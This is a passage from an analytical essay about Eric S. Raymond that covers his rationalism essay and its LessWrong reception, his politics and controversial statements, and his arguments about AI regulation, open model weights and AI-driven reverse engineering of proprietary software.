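The essay ends with a list of 26 works. Raymond starred the 18 that Yudkowsky has said he read, and checked the overlap with him by email. This is solid evidence that they read many of the same books, but the overlap is uneven. All six science fiction titles are starred. Of the four books on General Semantics, only S. I. Hayakawa's popular *Language in Thought and Action* is starred, which fits one commenter's memory that Yudkowsky gave up on Korzybski but read Hayakawa. None of the works by Peirce, Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine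 are starred.

Raymond's list also has little overlap with the works that mattered most to Yudkowsky. The books on rationality that Yudkowsky recommended most strongly included E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, and he put the papers of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky alongside them. Jaynes's book is on Raymond's list, but Raymond was only just reading it when the essay came out. Raymond agreed that he had been influenced more by analytic philosophy than Yudkowsky had, and less by probability theory.

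It is impressive that Raymond could predict Yudkowsky's reading, but his guesses would be better evidence if he had published them first. He also drew up the final list after seeing Yudkowsky's. One reader suggested adding K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, which Yudkowsky had reportedly credited with making him a transhumanist. Raymond replied that both had been on the list, but he had cut them to keep it focused on training people to think. This is reasonable, but the resulting history says little about the hopes for technology that Yudkowsky shared with the Extropians.

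Raymond also cited Nancy Lebovitz, a former LessWrong moderator, who read a draft and told him it was "Full of stuff I knew already." But she had known him since the 1970s, so her response is weak evidence that strangers were finding the same books on their own. Another commenter, who had also been a rationalist before Yudkowsky, had only the science fiction in common with Raymond, and had learned the 18th-century rationalism of Adam Smith and David Hume from their parents.

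Much of the rest depends on Raymond's memory, and he had already forgotten his first exchanges with Yudkowsky. The dates in his essays also differ slightly, though this doesn't affect his main claim. His 1995 essay mentions Korzybski before a turning point in his twelfth year, but in the 2021 essay he discovers General Semantics some time after reading "Gulf," when he was at least 13.

The older LessWrong discussion of Raymond's blog post offers some independent support for that claim. One commenter, apparently Richard Kennaway, had read Korzybski's *Science and Sanity* twice. He listed several ideas it shared with the Sequences and recommended the Sequences as the best modern substitute. He added that they covered causality and neuroscience, which Korzybski didn't. But another commenter had been disappointed to find so little direct influence from Korzybski on LessWrong.

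Both could be right, since Korzybski's ideas also spread through Hayakawa and through novels. Some of the resemblance may also have nothing to do with General Semantics. A third commenter had the impression, from the science writer Martin Gardner, that the good parts of Korzybski weren't original, in which case Yudkowsky could have found them in many other places. Raymond makes a good case that he and Yudkowsky had a similar education, but it's much harder to say how much any one of these books shaped the Sequences.

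### How LessWrong received it

Yudkowsky endorsed the history in a comment, writing that he didn't agree with every line but that "on the whole, this is well-informed and well-applied." (LessWrong's copies of the thread don't always show who wrote what, but this comment refers to "my other comment" rejecting a theory of meaning, and Raymond's reply to that other comment addresses Yudkowsky by name.) The site's moderators also chose the essay as a recommended post because it gave the community a sense of its own past.

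Readers revisited the essay when LessWrong reviewed its best posts of 2021. One reviewer valued the reading list more than the history, and had started or skimmed at least a dozen of the books. This reviewer wrote that LessWrong posts mostly cite each other and other blogs, so pointers to older books were welcome. Another liked the essay as a corrective to the idea that rationalists are "the only sane people."

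One reader did not accept Homo Novis as a model, and thought it was more important to know which situations make you irrational and avoid them, such as social media. A separate LessWrong post that April also discussed the subject.

Raymond asked readers how surprised they were, on a scale from 0 to 5, that he had written the essay, and got answers at both ends. Several had grown up reading his writing about hackers and now saw a connection to rationality, and one suggested the hacker ethos was a special case of it. Raymond thought hacker and rationalist culture both helped people reach a state of mind in which they stop taking ordinary assumptions for granted, and that this was why people in both liked to play with Zen.

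He also credited rationality with his own success, writing in the essay that it was no coincidence that he had changed the world after a long struggle to think better. In another comment he said that he became famous by applying anthropology, evolutionary psychology and libertarian economics to software engineering, although "the 'riches' part" had eluded him. This more specific claim is more believable, because his account of hackers as a gift culture clearly borrows from anthropology. But one successful career can't show that practicing rationality in general made the difference.

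### The argument about distant galaxies

Yudkowsky's main reservation was about what makes a statement meaningful. Raymond followed Peirce, who held that the meaning of an idea lies in its practical effects, a view Raymond calls predictivism. To call a stone hard, for example, is to say that most other things won't scratch it. Raymond thought Yudkowsky had taken more effort than necessary to reach the same position because he hadn't read Peirce, and considered this one of the few flaws in the Sequences.

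Yudkowsky replied that he didn't hold that position. The expansion of the universe will carry some galaxies so far away that nothing that happens in them afterward can affect us. The claim that they still exist makes no prediction that anyone here could check, but he considered it meaningful and true. He thought our words get their meaning through causes and effects that do reach us. Once words have meaning, we can use them to talk about things we will never observe.

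Raymond answered that the claim about galaxies is a prediction, because it means that we would detect them if we could make observations beyond the horizon. Peirce required only that a statement have a truth condition, a state of affairs that would make it true, even if nobody could test it. Raymond's example was Russell's teapot, an imaginary teapot orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars. It is either there or not, even if no telescope can find it yet. He challenged Yudkowsky to name any meaningful claim that couldn't be restated in terms of hypothetical observations.

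Yudkowsky objected that seeing past the horizon would violate the laws of physics, so nobody could anticipate it. He compared the galaxies to the other worlds in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate world. Some critics call these worlds meaningless because nobody can observe them. Yudkowsky asked why a believer in many worlds couldn't imagine traveling to another world if Raymond was allowed to imagine traveling faster than light to a galaxy.

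Raymond thought faster-than-light travel was very different from visiting another quantum world. The physicist Miguel Alcubierre found a solution to Einstein's equations that seems to permit faster-than-light travel, and we know roughly what the stars would look like from far away. Nothing similar exists for visiting another quantum world. Raymond added that this was something of a distraction from the main issue.

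Another commenter pointed out a problem with this reply. If the claim about galaxies is meaningful only because of a loophole in physics, then a proof that the loophole doesn't work would make the claim meaningless, and two people who knew different amounts of physics would disagree about whether it meant anything. The teapot example doesn't help either, because a good enough telescope could find the teapot without breaking any laws of physics.

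Raymond could avoid the problem by allowing observations that physics forbids, but then he would have to allow the other quantum worlds too. His test would also explain very little, because we can't say what an impossible observer would see without first assuming that the galaxy is there. Yudkowsky has the better argument on this point. For claims that somebody could test, though, both views lead you to ask what you would expect to see if the claim were true.

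## What has he argued in public about politics and about AI?

Raymond has published most of his political writing on Armed and Dangerous, a blog he started in 2002. He first kept it on the free service Blogspot, then moved it to ibiblio, an online library at the University of North Carolina. The blog has always covered other subjects too. Over four days in October 2003, Raymond (2003) speculated about how the 20th century might have gone if Germany had won the First World War, mocked the feminist writer Naomi Wolf for worrying that women can't compete with pornography, and argued that George W. Bush was much cleverer than his opponents thought. Around the time he wrote *Rationalism before the Sequences*, a stuck database server had frozen the blog and he was looking for a new host. It is unclear how active the blog is now.

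### Guns, war and the state

Raymond is a more radical libertarian than most. In a libertarianism FAQ on his website, he distinguished people who would keep a small state for police, courts and defense from anarchists like himself, who think a free market could provide law and security better. He objects to government partly because it is wasteful, but also because it claims a monopoly on force, which he doesn't trust anyone to hold.

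This is also his political case for gun rights. In 2012 the group Defense Distributed set out to design guns that anyone could make with a 3D printer. Raymond called its members "friends of freedom" and approved of anything that made it harder for governments and criminals to "monopolize the use of force." His point about criminals is doubtful, since they can print guns too.

Raymond makes a different argument, about character, in his essay "Ethics from the Barrel of a Gun." He argues that holding a loaded gun teaches people that the decision to fire is theirs alone, that good intentions don't stop a bullet, and that some choices can never be undone. He thinks ordinary people can learn to make such choices well, and that people who can are fit to govern themselves.

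Immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he warned that a political panic could do more damage than the terrorists had. But he later supported military action, including against Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In "An Anti-Idiotarian Manifesto" (2002), he attacked people on both the left and the right who he thought were making excuses for the attackers.

Many libertarians opposed the wars because governments at war raise taxes, spy on their citizens and set up new agencies, and rarely reverse all of this afterward. The objection is especially awkward for an anarchist like Raymond, because he wanted the world's most powerful state to use powers he thought no state should have. He could answer that self-defense is legitimate whoever does the defending. That argument fits Afghanistan fairly well, since its rulers were sheltering al-Qaeda, but it fits Iraq poorly, since Iraq had no part in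 the attacks and turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons.

In a post about Bush at the time of the Iraq war, Raymond listed American control of Iraq, Saddam's fall and a United Nations resolution supporting reconstruction as signs that Bush kept outwitting people who took him for a fool. He added that he wasn't judging whether Bush should have got his way. The post is shrewd about political tactics, but it was far too early to say that events in Iraq had gone as Bush planned.

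### The statements that drew most criticism

Raymond has written that police who treat a young black man behaving suspiciously as a near-imminent lethal threat "are being rational, not racist." He relies on differences in crime rates between groups, but these can't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who behave suspiciously in one group would attack an officer, and that the rate in another group is eight times as high. An officer who treated everyone who behaved suspiciously in the second group as a lethal threat would still be wrong more than 999 times out of 1,000.

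He also wrote that gay men "experimented with unfettered promiscuity in the 1970s and got AIDS as a consequence." Having many partners did help the virus spread, but nobody in the 1970s could have known about the risk, because doctors first described AIDS in 1981. The virus also infected people through blood transfusions, shared needles and heterosexual sex.

In 2015 he accused the Ada Initiative, a nonprofit that supported women in open technology, and similar groups of trying to set up male open-source leaders for rape accusations. He advised such men to "avoid even being alone, ever." Raymond relied on an anonymous source and offered no evidence that others could check. The allegation remains unproven, and it was a very serious one to publish on that basis.

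Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist and critic of Raymond, posted Raymond's most lurid lines on Twitter and offered to stop if technology workers gave money to the Great Slate, a campaign that raised funds for progressive candidates. Ptacek said that 20 people begged him to stop every time he posted them. By March 2018 his offer had raised an estimated $30,000 or more.

### Safety as an excuse for control

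On LessWrong, where he is usually milder, Raymond argued that online communities should reject "safety" as a goal because he thought it hands control to whoever is loudest about being offended. Another commenter replied that a forum can protect its members from personal attacks without protecting them from ideas. Raymond agreed that the distinction mattered, but said people deliberately stretch the meaning of "attack" to suppress ideas they dislike, for instance by treating someone who mentions a taboo word as if they had used it against somebody.

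The commenter replied, again fairly, that every rule can be abused and that a forum with no protection sinks to the level of its worst users. Raymond has a point about one kind of abuse, but that is hardly a reason for a community to give up on the goal.

In another discussion, about a rationalist living in Stalin's Russia, he wrote that his own experience of the United States since about 2014 had been "quite similar in kind, if not yet in degree." But the degree matters most here, because Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938 alone. Ben Pace of LessWrong made a gentler point, that a person who is always looking for plots will see many that aren't there, even if some are real. That caution also applies to Raymond's predictions about where AI regulation will lead.

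### Why he distrusts controls on AI

His main comments on AI come from a LessWrong discussion in which someone defended the existing system, arguing that companies can at least test their models before release. One reply mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the discussion probably dates from that year or later.

The dispute is about a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. If the developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model.

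Raymond accepted that nobody could guarantee a happy outcome. He argued that the best we can do is steer away from futures we already know we don't want, such as "a grinding totalitarianism" that its rulers justify as protection from killer AIs. His reasoning about how restricting AI could lead there is mostly implicit. To keep powerful AI away from the public, somebody has to control who may train or run models, and Raymond wouldn't trust any government with that power.

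He didn't trust the companies either. He wrote that in the history of proprietary software, getting to market first almost always beats quality. He saw no reason for this to change "simply because some people have strong opinions about AI risk."

This resembles a point he made about supply chains in 2022, when he warned that Russia's invasion of Ukraine could cause famine in countries that import wheat. He argued that spare stocks look like waste while trade is reliable, so investors prefer companies that do without them, and there are no reserves when trade breaks down. In both cases, those who are cautious lose out to their competitors. Most people who believe this would want the government to require some caution, so the argument is a little surprising from an anarchist.

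In his famine warning, Raymond relied on the analyst Peter Zeihan, who expected Ukraine to be a net importer of wheat for years, but Ukraine remained a large exporter. When a reader challenged Raymond's claim that sanctions would remove 40% of the raw material for the world's fertilizer, he thanked the reader and corrected it to 40% of the material for exported fertilizer.

Another commenter answered his point about testing by noting that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for some months and brought in outside experts, including ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. This refutes the idea that companies never test properly. But OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors at the time, so it risked less by waiting than it would have in a close race.

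ARC Evals later became the independent organization METR, which now thinks that testing just before release is not enough. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a powerful model can endanger the public while its developer is still building it or using it internally. METR wants companies to test earlier, forecast their next models' abilities and avoid building any that they can't handle safely. Raymond was right that tests before release are a weak safeguard, but METR's remedy is closer supervision of what happens inside the companies, which is far from totalitarian.

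A bigger problem with his rule about avoiding known bad futures is that human extinction is also one, so the rule can't be used to choose between the two dangers without probabilities. If a set of controls would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 3% and raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 1% to 2%, the controls would be worth having unless tyranny is more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. Raymond offers no such estimates, and without them "grinding totalitarianism" is only a possibility.

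*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the teaching and research group fast.ai, has a more careful version of his worry. If AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, rules that confine it to a few organizations would give them enormous power over everyone else. That imbalance could destroy society and might be impossible to undo, which is a good reason to choose controls carefully. Raymond's position also doesn't require thinking that AI is harmless, since more powerful AI lets its owners do more.

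### Nobody can recall published weights

The weakest point in the case for open models is that publishing one is irreversible. When a maintainer fixes a bug in an ordinary program, users install the new version because they want the program to work. If a published model turns out to be good at helping people make biological weapons, its developer can release a safer version, but anyone who wants a weapon will keep the old version and can train away its safeguards. Many eyeballs may help to discover the danger, but they won't remove it. The owner of a closed model can at least change it for everybody or switch it off.

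Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, saw a version of this problem early in the company's history. In a message that Willison reproduces on his blog, Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff," in which an AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He also wrote that sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, a reason that would not reassure people who share Raymond's view of companies.

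Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to openparliament.ca, he told Canadian legislators that people want models that can help discover new drugs, and asked whether those models should be open if they might also help someone create an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon.

The programmer antirez, who thinks AI may soon be very dangerous, expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company while its staff are testing a new model. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak it. The public would then have a model that nobody had finished testing, whereas developers usually publish open models after testing them and after similar closed ones have been on sale for a while. This is a strong argument against relying on secrecy, but better security can reduce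 the risk of a leak, while publishing a model guarantees that its weights are available.

How much this matters depends on the worst thing the model can do. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander is fairly relaxed about hacking. He thinks criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but he expects that the government would panic and ban the models long before the internet collapsed. Raymond shouldn't find that very comforting. Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier, though he takes some comfort from how bad most bioterrorists are at it.

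Releasing the plans for the printed guns that Raymond supported was irreversible in the same way. In May 2013 Defense Distributed posted the plans for a working pistol. The State Department made the group take them down within days, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. That is an advantage for someone who doesn't want the government to have sole control of force. But a pistol can kill only a few people at a time, and its owner can use it to stop an attacker. You can't defend yourself against an engineered virus by having one of your own. An open model could help scientists design a vaccine, but they would need time to make it and give it to people.

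So openness seems reasonable for models whose worst misuse a society can absorb, but the case for it fails for a model that could help someone kill millions. Someone has to find out which kind a model is before publishing it, and for a new model that will usually be the company that built it. Raymond's doubts about company testing therefore count against hasty open releases as well as closed ones. His lesson from handling guns, that some choices cannot be undone, also applies to releasing a model openly.

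It's less clear how dangerous he thinks AI is. His phrase about killer AIs mocked an excuse for tyranny, which isn't the same as denying the threat. When a LessWrong user invited him to an event, he couldn't attend but asked to hear about future ones, and said he could "add some value to the conversation about X-risks," meaning risks to humanity's survival. This suggests he doesn't consider the subject nonsense, though the term also covers pandemics and nuclear war. He seems to take the subject seriously while firmly rejecting one family of solutions.

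### "The end of software secrecy"

In October 2026 Raymond discussed what AI might do to proprietary software. *Quote of the day by software pioneer Eric S. Raymond* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reported him as saying that "the end of software secrecy is almost upon us," and presented the remark as a declaration of victory for the open-source movement after "a string of surprising incidents."

He was probably thinking of reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine and discards most of what made it readable, such as the programmers' comments and names. Companies that sell proprietary software usually ship only the instructions. A skilled person can work backward from these to something like the original, but the work is slow. AI models are good at guessing what a piece of code is for, so they can suggest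 names and explanations much faster. An engineer can then check a reconstruction by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the results.

AI seems to have improved quickly at reverse engineering compiled programs. In March, FOSS Force's *AI Is Open Source's Big Moment* (2026) said that models could not yet fully reconstruct a complex program, because they were less reliable at identifying the exact operations in compiled code than at getting the gist. But an AI agent could already search thousands of compiled programs for possible security flaws in an afternoon. By late November, O'Malley (2026) was telling readers in *Software changed forever a few months ago* that reverse engineering would change the technology they use.

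If secrecy no longer hides a program's flaws from attackers, one of the main practical arguments for closed code is much weaker. Its users would face the same attackers, but, as FOSS Force pointed out, only defenders with the source code can act on the flaws a search finds. AI might also strengthen Linus's law on security flaws, where it is weakest. AI helps attackers too, so the benefit depends on who looks first and how fast the maintainers can respond.

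Still, "the end" is too strong. Many companies, including those behind the leading closed AI models, now run their software on their own servers, so customers never get a copy to take apart. Being able to read a program also doesn't make it open source, because the Open Source Definition requires legal permission to change and share it.

AI can also weaken open source's legal protections. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) describes how a developer can have AI rewrite an open-source program and release the result under a different license, or none. Perens, who founded the Open Source Initiative with Raymond, has confirmed that this could be done to any open-source code. It would do the most harm to licenses like Stallman's GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code.

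Raymond may not mind much, since he said in 2005 that open source no longer needed that license. He argued that companies that closed their code would lose to competitors that kept theirs open. Easy rewriting of code by AI would test that belief harder than anything he had in mind then, because a company could take a whole community's work and keep its own improvements secret without breaking a license.
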